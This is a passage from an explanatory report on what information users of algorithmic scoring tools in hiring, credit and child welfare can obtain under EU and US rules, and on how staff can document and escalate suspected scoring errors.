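The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would oblige suppliers to answer most of the eight questions. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and planned changes. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the training data and performance for particular groups. But the supplier must give these instructions to the organisation that uses the system, and a recruiter there may never see them.

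Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output and decide to disregard it. Article 26 requires the employer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for uses such as employment and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The original Act exempted most systems already in use on the start date unless their design later changed significantly, so some users may have to wait longer.

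The same amendment weakened a training duty that covers AI systems of every kind. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) they only have to take measures to support its development. The regulation's preamble cites the burden on smaller companies as one reason. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* adds that the law does not require any specific level of literacy. A loan officer given half an hour of training would therefore find it hard to argue that this falls below the legal standard.

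In the United States, clinicians briefly had a stronger right to information. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that, starting in January 2025, federally certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 facts about it available to users, including who built the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed and its known risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the descriptions had to be in plain language and available on the screen or through a link. A nurse could look them up without depending on the hospital to pass them on.

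The government is now abolishing this requirement. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised a rule that eliminates the "model cards" containing these facts (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, on 27 December 2026, with a few changes following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule as much narrower than the December 2025 proposal, but it still eliminates the model cards.

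Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency's reasons included a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, but the requirement lasted only two years. The list of 31 facts could also help hospital staff who choose these tools or investigate complaints about them, though few nurses probably opened it during a shift. Suppliers may still provide the information voluntarily. A hospital that values it could save what its software displays now and ask for the same facts in its next contract.

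Recruiters in New York City can consult a different document, the published summary of a bias audit. Cen and Alur describe a local law, in effect since 2023, under which employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary that compares scores or selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law does not require the auditor to test whether people with high scores do the job well, so a satisfactory summary helps a recruiter answer question 5 but not question 4.

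### When to escalate, and with what record

The supplier's own monitoring may not catch a fault first. In Douglas County, the software calculated a 100-day average for each input and raised an alert if the average stayed outside its normal range for 30 days. The developers chose these settings to avoid false alarms. The check therefore takes at least a month to report a fault, and it may never detect one that affects only a few families. Vaithianathan and colleagues point out that if half the people in the data were men and someone accidentally swapped the codes for men and women, the averages would not change, although the predictions could become much worse. A caseworker who could see the inputs would notice the error in the first file.

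The right person to tell depends on what the user has found.

| Finding | Whom to tell | What to attach |
|---|---|---|
| Following the score could put someone in danger or deny them something they are due | The supervisor, before anyone acts on the score | The fact that the score misses, and where it is recorded |
| An input contradicts the file | The staff who maintain the data | Both values, and the date and time of the run |
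| An unchanged case gets a different score | Technical staff, who can contact the supplier | The log of both runs, with inputs and version numbers |
| Several scores seem wrong in the same way | The manager responsible for the tool | Every case checked, including those that looked right |
| The supplier won't say what the score predicts | The manager who signed the contract | The questions asked and the replies |

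Only the first of these has to interrupt a decision, and the user shouldn't wait for a technical diagnosis. If a child seems to be in danger, it doesn't matter whether the low score came from a lost record or a badly chosen outcome.

When users suspect a pattern of errors, the number of cases they checked matters as much as the number of errors they found. Suppose a caseworker compares 40 low scores with the files and finds that three are missing part of the family's history. That is 7.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 20 percent. If the office produces 1,000 low scores a year, roughly 30 to 200 families could be affected. A manager can act on that estimate, whereas "I keep seeing wrong scores" doesn't show how common the problem is. Colleagues who keep logs can pool them to narrow the range.

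The report should end with a question that someone can answer, such as "Did the tool use the five referrals listed in this file?" Some Allegheny workers got only a general defence of the score in reply to their comments. A specific question is harder to answer that way, particularly if the user asks for a reply by a certain date and sends a copy to a supervisor.

If no answer comes, the user can go to the manager who can stop the office using the score. After checking what confidentiality rules allow, the user may also be able to go to a professional body, a union or a regulator. From December 2027, the AI Act will require European employers to tell the supplier and the authorities if they have reason to think that a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers are unlikely to learn of such a danger unless frontline staff can report it.
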